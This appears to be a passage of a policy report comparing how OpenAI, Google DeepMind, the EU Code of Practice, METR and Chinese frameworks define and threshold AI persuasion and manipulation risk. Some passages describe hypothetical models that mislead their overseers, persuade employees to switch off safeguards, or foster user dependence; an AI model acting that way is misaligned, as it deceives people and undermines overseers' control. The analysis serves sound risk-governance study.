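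The games have some value because researchers can't ethically run hundreds of real scams, and a developer that plays the same game with each new model may notice a sudden jump in ability. But to learn how the jump would affect people, the developer would have to study people. Akbulut and colleagues, for instance, recorded whether participants would sign a petition or donate a small sum after talking to a model, and compared them with a group that hadn't talked to an AI.

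### Cost, quality and reach

For an op-ed, the scarce resource is often the audience, whereas OpenAI's scale is based on the scarcity of persuasive content. People read a column in a reputable newspaper partly because they trust the newspaper, and an editor had to choose that column from many others. A model could write ten thousand columns of the same quality in a day, but hardly anyone would read them on an unknown blog. Matching the quality of an op-ed is therefore a much smaller step towards changing public opinion than the Medium level implies.

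OpenAI's reasoning fits fraud better. A romance scammer may spend weeks talking to each victim, so their time limits the number of victims. A model that can hold an ordinary conversation removes much of that limit, even if it is no more charming than the scammer. The comparison with a cheap workforce seems right here, and a Medium rating indicates a real risk.

Political canvassing falls somewhere in between. GPT-4o's spoken conversations had 65 percent of the effect of human ones. If a campaign could afford either 1,000 conversations with human canvassers or 100,000 with the model, the model's conversations would have 65 times the total effect, provided 100,000 people were willing to talk to it. The difference might not matter a week later, since so little of the effect lasted in OpenAI's study. OpenAI still rated the voice version Low, because the levels compare only how persuasive the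 content is. None of them includes a price or a number of messages, even though low cost is the main reason for having the scale.

At the highest levels of persuasive capability, quality matters more than cost. A model that could persuade almost anyone would be dangerous even if every conversation were expensive, because one conversation with the right official might be enough to obtain a state secret. A company worried about scammers using its model as cheap labour would watch for large numbers of similar conversations, and could easily miss a single conversation with an official.

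Fake video fits the scale poorly. The definition includes static content, but the levels compare a model's work with increasingly persuasive human work. A fake recording of a riot affects viewers because they think the riot happened, not because it is well argued or well written. Shaky, badly framed footage might convince them more than a polished film. The closest human equivalent is probably a genuine recording, which a campaigner can make only if a riot takes place.

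Kowatek's *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 is better at convincing other AIs to give it money* reports that by early 2025 OpenAI was revising its methods to examine real-world persuasion risks, such as the large-scale distribution of misleading information. In April the company stopped testing for persuasion under the framework. Its recent models had already reached Medium by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

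## Whether persuasion is severe enough for a safety framework

OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025), from late February of that year, rates a new research agent Medium for persuasion. Seven weeks later, the company published a second version of its Preparedness Framework that no longer covered persuasion. OpenAI gave its reason in half a sentence: persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It listed five criteria, which it had based partly on Meta's framework, and didn't say which of them persuasion fails:

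- Plausible: there is a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one believable threat model ends in severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: without advanced AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
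- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome happens, people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a single risk that meets all five criteria. It isn't enough for one scenario to be severe and another to be easy to measure. This makes it harder for persuasion to qualify, because its best-known dangers are strongest on different criteria. Someone could use a persuasive model to steal an election, incite mass violence or defraud millions of people. A flood of convincing falsehoods could also gradually erode people's trust in news, courts and each other, without anyone planning it.

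### Deaths, dollars and votes

All four dangers are plausible in OpenAI's sense, since the criterion requires only a causal path. The path is shortest for fraud, where the victim believes the message and sends the money. It is long but not far-fetched for loss of trust, because people who no longer believe health officials may refuse a vaccine during an epidemic, and some of them may die.

Incitement meets the severity criterion fairly easily, because massacres can kill thousands and OpenAI asks for only one believable threat model. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the radio station RTLM urged its listeners to kill Tutsi, though scholars still disagree about how many of the killings the broadcasts caused. A model that wrote a different appeal for every village and replied to anyone who hesitated might incite more killings than the broadcasts did.

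Fraud is harder to classify as severe. If each victim lost 10,000 dollars, it would take 20 million victims for losses to reach 200 billion dollars. Many gangs using the same model might cause that much loss over several years, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether to add their crimes together. It seems willing to do so in cybersecurity, where one reason it gives for the High threshold is that a model could greatly increase the volume of existing attacks. By the same reasoning, the harm from many separate scams should probably be added together too.

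A stolen election is a grave wrong on almost any view, but it doesn't in itself kill anyone or destroy a measurable amount of wealth. Under OpenAI's definition, it counts as severe only because of what the winner does next, such as starting a war that a fairly elected government might also have started.

The case that persuasion isn't severe therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's choice to count deaths and dollars. A company can use these measures to compare very different risks, but they leave out the loss of self-government, which is what many people fear most from persuasive AI.

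The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the severe harm or death of "many individuals", and it still tracked persuasion. The 2025 version kept the monetary bar and changed "many" to "thousands", which is too small a change to explain why OpenAI removed persuasion. It seems more likely that OpenAI included persuasion in 2023 without holding it strictly to that bar, and began to do so in 2025.

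### Whether tests can track the harm

OpenAI had been publishing persuasion ratings for months, so tests existed, but the measurability criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. A model's ability to out-argue most users of a Reddit forum is weak evidence of whether it could start a massacre. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, describes the tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations", but the persuasion tests of the time were not mature.

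Tests for biological weapons are also indirect, but they measure skill, which many would-be attackers lack. Most people can't incite a massacre because they lack an audience, an existing hatred to exploit and armed followers, none of which a model can provide. Fraud is easier to test because the harmful act is a conversation followed by a payment, and researchers can stage a small, harmless version with volunteers.

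In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own. This is some evidence that a company can write a usable threshold, although Google still calls its threshold exploratory.

OpenAI also left persuasion out of its "Research Categories", which the new version of its framework introduced for capabilities that fall short of the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. These categories can include risks that OpenAI can't yet measure. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for them, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, even though OpenAI concedes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

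OpenAI did not state its reason for excluding persuasion, and the best evidence of it is that persuasion was left off the research list. If measurement had been the only problem, persuasion could have joined nuclear weapons on that list. The omission suggests that OpenAI doubted whether persuasion could cause severe harm at all. The sentence that excludes persuasion also supports this reading, because it begins by describing the framework as focused on risks that meet "a specific definition of severe harms".

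Parts of the old category are on the research list under other names. In 2023, OpenAI placed deception and social engineering under persuasion. In the 2025 version, social engineering is part of Long-range Autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan such as a cyberattack without human direction, and deception is part of Undermining Safeguards. These categories cover a model that tricks an employee into revealing a password or misleads the people who oversee it, but not one that helps a person mislead the public.

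### What is new since 2021, and what people can undo

Persuasion could meet OpenAI's net-new criterion, even though governments spread propaganda and gangs ran scams long before 2021. Under that criterion, an outcome is new if it was previously impossible for that kind of attacker or at that price. A campaign that once needed a government office full of writers would qualify if one person with a model could now run it.

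It is hard to show that a shortage of writers limited such campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that the people the company catches still depend on websites and social media accounts, and that one Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model. Making text easier to produce doesn't give a campaign accounts that people follow. Fraud again has a stronger claim to be a new threat, because a scammer's own time limits how many victims they can talk to. The case for incitement is weaker, since a Rwandan radio station incited violence in 1994 without AI.

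In OpenAI's definition, "instantaneous or irremediable" describes how the harm unfolds once the outcome happens. The phrase is misleading because it seems to rule out anything that builds slowly. Biological weapons meet this criterion even though growing a pathogen may take months, because the harm follows quickly once somebody releases it. By the same logic, a massacre would meet it even if months of propaganda led up to it, because the deaths are immediate and irreversible.

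Elections are a less clear case, because the harm can sometimes be undone. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence reports of a covert campaign on TikTok, and the country voted again the following May. A country can do this only if someone discovers the interference early and the courts are still independent. Banks sometimes refund victims of fraud. Loss of trust is the slowest of the four harms and may be the hardest to repair, because any correction has to come from institutions that people have stopped believing.

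Incitement is thus severe and irreversible, but it is hard to measure in advance and isn't obviously new. Fraud is easier to measure and has changed more since 2021, but it may not be large enough to count as severe. Given what was known in April 2025, OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that no single danger met all five criteria, but it published no assessment showing that it had checked.

### Critics of the removal and their opponents

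OpenAI argued that many of the challenges around persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". In his blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted it for many of the challenges, but not for the top of OpenAI's own 2023 scale, where a model can get almost anyone to act against their natural interest. He argued that no society could adapt to that, even with advance warning. He thought OpenAI shouldn't leave the problem to society at the High level either.

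Mowshowitz found only one criterion that might exclude persuasion, the requirement that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He sees the point of it, since people can often deal with a slow, reversible harm after it starts. But persuasion may be different, because the people who would have to reverse it are the people the model has persuaded. A strong enough model could convince them, and perhaps other AI systems, that it wasn't dangerous. On this view, OpenAI assumed that future persuasion would be as reversible as ordinary persuasion.

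The evidence since then gives his scenario little direct support. In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, a later correction could undo the effect of a conversation promoting a conspiracy theory. But those models were far less capable than the ones he has in mind, and participants had no reason to avoid the correction. Someone a model had persuaded to distrust every other source of information might never read a correction.

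Mowshowitz also argued that the purpose of a framework is to track dangers long before they arrive. This is a good reason to make persuasion a research category, which would have taken OpenAI little effort, but a weaker reason to keep letting a persuasion rating block a release, because nobody had a test that could distinguish a High model from a Medium one.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes another critic, Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, who objected that the decision "ignores context". She argued that persuasion may be extremely dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI and to people in authoritarian states. This is in effect an objection to how high the bar is, because a chatbot that talked one child into self-harm would do something terrible but fall far short of thousands of deaths. OpenAI replies in a footnote that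 its wider safety work also covers harms below the bar. Protection in the cases Radsch describes therefore depends mainly on how good that wider work is, and the framework doesn't show this.

Oren Etzioni, founder of TrueMedia, a group offering tools against AI-manipulated media, thought "downgrading deception" was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a trend of companies dropping risks from their lists just as their models get closer to posing them.

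Bogen's worry has some basis, since OpenAI's o1 model had come fairly close to what OpenAI called superhuman performance on the forum test. But the research agent of February 2025 was rated Medium in all four categories, and OpenAI still kept biology and cybersecurity, so closeness to a threshold can't fully explain why it dropped persuasion.

Some people who work on AI safety agreed with OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a largely critical commentary on the new version, agrees with the removal. Its author was somewhat worried about models that manipulate or deceive, but less so about models that change people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus. Goldman and Kahn quote an anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI who thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service. He added that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, and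 more "amorphous and ambivalent" than help with a chemical or cyber attack.

It is hard to set a threshold for persuasion because the same ability has both good and harmful uses. A company can make a model refuse detailed questions about pathogens without most customers noticing, but making it less persuasive would probably also make it worse at teaching, giving medical advice and talking people out of conspiracy theories. If OpenAI had rated a model High for persuasion, it would have had to either withhold a useful model or add safeguards that nobody had designed.

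Terms of service work best against people who need the product for a long time. An influence operation that runs for months on OpenAI's own service gives the company many chances to notice and ban it. Terms of service do nothing against someone who steals a copy of the model. In 2023, a High score for persuasion would by itself have required tighter security against theft. Since April 2025, only the remaining tracked categories can trigger that requirement. The difference may be small for the strongest language models, because a model such as Astra already needs strict security because of its hacking ability.

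A video generator is unlikely to help anyone grow a pathogen or hack a bank, so persuasion was probably the only tracked category where it could have scored highly. OpenAI had removed that category by the time it released Sora 2 that autumn.

OpenAI seems to have counted fake media among the risks it was moving out of its safety framework. As examples of its work on society-wide solutions, OpenAI cites its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that sets a technical standard for recording where a file came from, and its support for provenance bills in Florida and California. These measures suit images and recordings much better than arguments, because a clip is no longer evidence of a riot once viewers know it came from Sora, while a chatbot's good argument is still good when readers know its source. In a June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) put deepfakes and provenance under "AI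 resilience in a changing world", next to education and jobs, rather than under "Safety".

### The return of the subject as "harmful manipulation"

Thirteen months after removing persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework that covers manipulation. OpenAI wrote this Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May, to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements, mainly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (Senate Bill 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice. The Preparedness Framework, which does not cover manipulation, "remains the foundation" of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks.

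In the new document, OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy. The 2023 scale rated how persuasive a model's content was, while the new definition concerns what people do with the content. A stolen election, which barely counts as severe harm under the 2025 definition of that term, is now a central case. Fake protest videos would fit the new definition if they were part of a coordinated campaign, but a single clip from a hoaxer acting alone probably wouldn't.

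The threshold for harm is also much lower. The systemic risks in this framework include any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to 1 billion dollars in property damage or losses, from a single incident. If "thousands" of deaths means at least 2,000, and "hundreds of billions" means at least 200 billion dollars, these thresholds are 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for money. A fraud that took 10,000 dollars from each victim would need 100,000 victims to reach the threshold, instead of 20 million, if a regulator treated all 100,000 scams as one incident.

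OpenAI doesn't explain which law each part came from, but the figures come from California's act. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. (OpenAI's version mentions only deaths.) Under the act, the harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

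Swaying public opinion isn't on California's list. Fraud is included only as theft by false pretences. A model that ran a billion-dollar scam by itself could qualify, but a gang's use of a model to write its messages probably couldn't.

Harmful manipulation as a risk category came from the European Code, which names it among the risks that signatories must assess. This requirement was still in doubt in April 2025, when some members of the European Parliament, according to Goldman and Kahn, were complaining that the latest draft had made it voluntary to test models for spreading disinformation and undermining democracy.

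The Californian figures and the European category don't fit together well, because election interference seldom causes 50 deaths or a billion dollars of property loss in one incident. OpenAI avoids a contradiction by defining its scope as risks of severe harm "including" those above the threshold, so a risk can count without reaching it. But OpenAI then has no stated measure of how much manipulation would be too much.

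Manipulation is the only one of the four risks for which OpenAI sets no tiers and doesn't estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. Instead, OpenAI offers two sentences about research and one about monitoring. It calls its approach exploratory because of the "nascency" of the area. That description is odd, because OpenAI set persuasion thresholds in 2023 and published ratings against them until 2025, although its old tests measured changes of opinion and not the effects of a campaign.

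Before accepting the remaining risk from a model, OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category and adds a safety margin. It has also sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it couldn't rule this out. Neither precaution can work for manipulation, which has no tiers and so no thresholds.

Listing the risk still commits OpenAI not to release a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, and to write down why it considers any remaining risks acceptable and what might change that. For models under the EU's AI Act, it must update its report to regulators if it has good grounds to think the justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. If its investigators found a large election campaign that depended on a newly released model, OpenAI would have to reconsider whether the risk was acceptable and perhaps add safeguards, but voters would already have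 seen the material.

OpenAI has promised to review this framework at least once a year and to publish any material changes within 30 days. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, had recorded only formatting changes by 10 September (*OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework*, 2026). This is weak evidence that the framework is unchanged, because ConductAtlas tracks the announcement page and the framework itself is in a separate file.

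OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, already under way in August 2026, will probably change more. Most of the document dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and models are now approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. In September, OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 thresholds to Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes plans for stronger monitoring, security and training to make models behave as intended, but doesn't mention persuasion.

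## Capability as the power to change beliefs and behaviour

OpenAI's 2023 scale rated a model by the quality of the content it could produce. Google and the European Union instead define the danger by whether a model changes what people believe or do. This definition is closer to what most people fear from persuasive AI, but it is harder to test because the effect depends on the audience as well as the model.

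### Google's threshold, phrase by phrase

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it said put Google DeepMind's earlier research on manipulation into practice. A model reaches the threshold if it is manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in "identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of interactions with the model and reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, keeps this wording and still describes the threshold as exploratory.

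Google doesn't define "manipulative". If it uses the word as El-Sayed and colleagues do, a model that changed minds with sound evidence would not count as manipulative, however many minds it changed.

"Systematically" and "substantially" are separate conditions, and Google gives no figure for either. Suppose a chatbot talks to 10,000 people about their savings. If it persuades three of them to send everything to a stranger, the change is substantial for those three but hardly systematic. Raising everyone's trust in a dubious investment by one point out of 100 would be a systematic change, but hardly a substantial one.

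The threshold also requires a change in both beliefs and behaviour. Costello and colleagues tested a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories. It probably had a systematic and substantial effect, but their main result concerned only beliefs, and the model mostly used evidence.

Google's threshold covers only "identified high stakes contexts", so Google can disregard a model that is very persuasive only in low-stakes matters, such as selling shoes. The framework doesn't list the contexts. Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation in public policy, finance and health, which may be the kind of context Google has in mind. Because Google does the identifying, a chatbot that drew people into a cult might not count if Google hadn't identified that context.

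The phrase "over the course of interactions" allows for slow influence. A tester who followed a whole relationship, not just single messages, might catch someone like Gorin's plotter. The phrase also suggests that the person who changes must be talking to the model, so it is unclear whether forwarded articles and clips count.

Google lists the threshold under misuse, so it is meant for cases where a person uses the model to manipulate others. But a companion app might learn to keep lonely users dependent on it without anyone planning it. Those users could be manipulated as badly as a scammer's victims, yet the case doesn't fit a misuse threshold well.

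Applying the harm clause involves calculating expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose that, without generative AI, there is a 1 percent chance each year that a propaganda campaign sets off violence that kills 5,000 people. The expected harm is 50 deaths a year. If a model raises the chance to 3 percent, the expected harm rises to 150 deaths a year, so the model adds 100. It is unclear whether Google would call this severe, because the company gives no figure and "severe scale" could refer to the 5,000 deaths or to the 100 expected deaths the model adds.

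According to a footnote that covers all of Google's misuse thresholds, "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. A model can therefore reach the threshold even if an equally manipulative rival is already on sale. The rival matters later, when Google decides whether releasing its own model would add much risk.

Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has set them for weapons of mass destruction and for models that might undermine human control, but not for manipulation. It said it might add others. If a model made it easy to defraud a few thousand people, Google might well act under its ordinary policies, but no level in the framework would require it to.

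### Moderate security for a slow harm

Google recommends a level of security for each threshold, to stop outsiders from stealing or altering a model's weights. The levels follow a 1-to-5 scale from the research organisation RAND. For manipulation, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. The extra measures may include background checks, staff who look for insider threats, and simulated attacks by skilled intruders. Google recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate the company's own AI research.

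Google says it did not choose a higher security level because the harm would unfold fairly slowly and society has workable defences against large-scale misuse. Stronger security would also slow down the company's researchers, and Google doesn't think the risk justifies that.

This argument is convincing for a long influence operation. If someone used a stolen model to run thousands of fake accounts for a year, journalists, platforms and rival politicians would have time to notice. The argument is weaker for a rumour that starts a run on a bank, which can do its damage in a day or two, and it doesn't cover a conversation with one official, which nobody else may ever see. The social defences also consist of people, whom a sufficiently manipulative model might persuade too, as Mowshowitz argued about OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion.

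The level is a poor guide to how dangerous Google thinks manipulation is, because biological weapons and cyberattacks have the same level. Google concedes that defences against biological weapons are hard to build, but it expects that the people who would gain most from the model's help couldn't steal the model.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, reports that earlier versions recommended plain level 2 for misuse. It welcomes the increase but criticises the lack of outside accountability. Google says it may involve external experts "as needed", but not when it would involve them or what they would see. This is a bigger problem for manipulation than for most risks, since Google alone decides which contexts count, how large a change is substantial and how much harm is severe.

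### The European Union's definition

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires the developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to comply. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

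The Code defines harmful manipulation as risks from enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". Google's threshold requires a change in both beliefs and behaviour, but under the Code, distorting either is enough. A campaign that convinced millions of people that an election was rigged would qualify even if they still voted as planned.

"Distortion" is harder to apply than "change" because it implies a comparison with what people would have believed or done without improper interference. A voter who switches parties after reading accurate information has changed, but few people would call that a distortion. The Code doesn't explain how to distinguish the two. "Strategic" presumably excludes accidents, though the Code doesn't say whether the strategy must be a person's or could be the model's.

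The distortion must come from "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Including decision-makers is sensible, because a model that misled one central banker could do more damage than one that misled a small town. This wording excludes most private harm. If a chatbot persuaded one pensioner to hand over her savings, that would not be harmful manipulation under the Code, although a scheme that did the same to a large part of the population might be.

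The Code lists three means, "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". It does not qualify "persuasion", so only the word "distortion" excludes honest argument from the definition. The European Commission defines deception unusually broadly, as model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, whether or not there is intent. Under the Code, a chatbot that kept giving voters the wrong election date because of an error in its training would be engaging in deception, although most people would call it misinformation.

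The rest of the entry lists abilities signatories must consider, including greatly improved persuasion, deception and targeting, "particularly through multi-turn interactions" and where people are unaware of the influence or couldn't reasonably detect it. The emphasis on undetected influence resembles Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's view that manipulation is hidden influence. But "particularly" only adds emphasis, so open pressure and one-off messages can count too.

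To count as systemic under the Code, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the European market. A troll farm that wrote its posts with a small model from several years ago would therefore probably fall outside the Code, even if it changed the result of an election. Speed and irreversibility strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic, but they are not required. A gradual loss of trust in the news could therefore qualify, although it fits poorly with OpenAI's 2025 criteria.

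The Code also lists sources of risk, including a model's tendency to manipulate or deceive as well as its ability to do so. The companion app that makes its users dependent without anyone planning it fits better under the Code than under Google's misuse threshold, as long as it has enough users.

### What signatories must do

A signatory must write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The framework must set out the company's risk tiers, the safeguards required at each tier, and an estimate of when the company will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. The company runs lighter tests throughout a model's development and a full assessment before putting it on the market. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again. It must also report on each model and on any serious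 incident.

Little is known about how to measure manipulation, and both Google and OpenAI give this as a reason for treating their approach as exploratory. The Code, by contrast, invokes the precautionary principle, especially for risks that scientific data can't yet fully assess, so a lack of good tests is not a reason to leave manipulation aside.

The category of harmful manipulation seems to have become more specific during drafting. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for companies based on the Code's third draft, lists it among the four risks and summarises it as the ability to manipulate people in large numbers and so do large-scale harm. The Code's final text names decision-makers and the means of influence. It drops large-scale harm from the definition and relies instead on the general conditions for systemic risks. This comparison is rough because METR's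 summary may simplify the draft.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine the models' developers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

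It would be difficult to fine a company over manipulation in particular, because the Commission would have to show that the company had assessed the risk badly, and the Code contains no figure or test to compare the assessment with. Fining a company that skipped the assessment altogether would be much easier.

### Too abstract for elections

The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) welcomed the Code's mention of democratic processes but called the language abstract and lacking in "actionable clarity". The Partnership, a network of organisations that support democracy, wanted the Code to name concrete threats, such as fake calls that discourage people from voting, invented news about candidates or voting procedures, and forged election records. It proposed a separate category for civic discourse and elections, similar to one in the EU's Digital Services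 Act, which regulates online platforms. Under harmful manipulation, it wanted explicit references to disinformation, targeted political advertising, deepfakes and synthetic voices.

The Partnership wanted this from the Code because, it argues, the AI Act barely covers elections. The Act bans some manipulative systems, but only if someone can prove significant harm and a direct causal link. It also treats systems that can influence elections as high-risk, but only if that is their intended use, and a general chatbot or image generator has many uses.

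The complaint about abstraction is fair. An engineer who reads "strategic distortion" has little idea what to test, but could easily check whether a model will write a fake notice that a polling station has moved. Still, a list of bad uses doesn't show how capable a model must be to be dangerous. Almost any model can write a fake notice, so companies using such a list might test for refusals and ignore how well a model manipulates people. Some of the Partnership's other concerns, such as governments using AI without explaining how, have little to do with a model's capabilities.

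The Partnership also objects that companies can opt out of the Code "without consequence", citing Meta. This is overstated, because Meta is still subject to the AI Act. But the Act doesn't discuss harmful manipulation as a systemic risk in as much detail as the Code does, so a company outside the Code has more room to argue that it needn't assess that risk.

According to the European Partnership for Democracy, only 11 percent of the participants in the drafting were civil society organisations, while nearly half came from industry. That may help explain why the text uses the vocabulary of AI companies more than that of election observers.

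### The tier that METR left blank

Signatories need tiers and might copy them from a template, such as METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR updated in August 2025 in response to the final version of the Code. For most of the four risks, the template suggests a tier that a company could measure. For example, a model reaches the cyberattack tier if it succeeds half the time on hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

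For manipulation, METR's template says that a company should define a measurable risk tier and repeats the Code's definition, but leaves the tier itself blank ("Risk tier: …"). It gives no number, test result or description of what a dangerous model could do. It includes example disaster scenarios for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation.

Under the template's safeguards, a company should avoid training its model to influence users secretly, publish the instructions it gives the model, filter and monitor conversations, and ban manipulative uses. It should also work with businesses that build on the model, such as social media platforms, which might limit uses that unfairly favour one political group. These steps are sensible, but without a tier they apply equally to a weak model and a very dangerous one.

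METR suggests two studies as possible tests, one by Anthropic on the persuasiveness of language models and one by academics on AI-generated propaganda. In both, people read a written passage. The Code is most concerned with conversations, and even a very high score on these tests would not show how persuasive a model is in conversation. METR also warns that test scores have no clear link to real-world harm.

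In a November 2025 revision, METR (2025) added monitoring for large-scale political propaganda to the safeguards but left the tier blank. By then it had made other tiers more detailed and added a harder one for cyberattacks. The revision also places models with extreme or superhuman persuasive ability in the tier for sabotage, which concerns models that undermine the safety work of the company that built them. An employee whom the model could persuade to switch off a safeguard would be a weak point in any security system.

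Under the November text, companies may use something other than tiers only for risks outside the four named in the Code. If METR is right, OpenAI's framework for the European rules falls short because it sets no tiers for manipulation. Google's one threshold is enough only until a model reaches it, because the Code also calls for at least one tier beyond what a company's models can already do.

A company could write a tier in METR's style. A model might reach it if, in hour-long conversations, it got adults to make a choice that went against their stated interests and left them worse off twice as often as skilled human persuaders could. The company could measure this, at least for choices involving small sums of money. But it would still have to guess how such a rate would translate into a stolen election or a massacre, and METR left that guess out.

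### Other companies' frameworks

Most of the other large American developers have not set a threshold for persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged in a note to the October 2024 version of its framework that highly persuasive models might be risky, but considered the capability too poorly understood to include. The frameworks that Meta and Microsoft published in February 2025 didn't track it either. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Microsoft's also covered nuclear and radiological weapons and models that act on their own.

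*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that xAI's framework covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The review made the seemingly modest recommendation that xAI either add persuasion or explain why it had left it out. Anthropic's note at least gives outsiders a reason to argue with, whereas silence could mean that a company judged the risk small or never considered it.

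Companies that signed the Code's safety chapter now have to assess harmful manipulation even if their voluntary frameworks leave out persuasion. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate document for the Californian and European rules. Meta, by contrast, has made no commitment on manipulation under the Code.

### Red and yellow lines in China

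The main Chinese framework treats persuasion as a frontier risk alongside cyberattacks and biological threats. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, wrote it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework sets red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger safety measures.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the first report on models' results, placed most of them past the yellow line for persuasion and none past a red line for any risk. No model had reached the yellow line for cyberattacks. So the same generation of models triggered a warning about persuasion in Shanghai while several American companies weren't tracking that risk. This is partly because the yellow line is much easier to cross than Google's threshold, which requires harm on a severe scale.

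The laboratory's definition is also broader. The updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion and manipulation together as causing significant shifts in opinion through dialogue, "especially" by unfair or hidden means. Such means make a case worse, but the definition doesn't require them, so a chatbot that talked people out of a conspiracy theory would count as successful at persuasion and manipulation.

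In one experiment, Liu and colleagues counted any movement towards the model's side as successful persuasion. By that measure, all ten models they tested succeeded more than four times in five. Because every model did so well, the measure is not much help in identifying which of them is dangerous, though their report also gives the average size of the shift.

The definition covers shifts in the opinions of other AI models as well as people's, and in that experiment the target was a model. Including models makes some sense now that people let AI agents make purchases and decisions for them, because someone could cheat a person by persuading their agent. It also changes which safeguards are relevant, because models can be trained to resist persuasion and nobody has a comparable way to retrain the public. Liu and colleagues trained two small models to hold on to their opinions under pressure,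 which cut the average shift by 62 percent in one and 49 percent in the other.

The Chinese approach also covers "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases such models, applies the same red and yellow lines to them. After release, the developer can't see how people use the model, withdraw it or stop them from removing its safeguards. Users can also remove any mechanism for labelling its output as AI-generated, which, according to the framework, makes manipulation campaigns cheaper and extends their reach.

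Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models should act at lower levels of capability than developers who keep control of their models. They estimate risk from where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Google also relies on society's defences when it argues for moderate security, but it treats them as a general reason to do less. The Chinese framework would require a developer to assess how strong those defences are. The same model could therefore receive different risk estimates in a country with trusted broadcasters and a country at war.

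### The definitions compared

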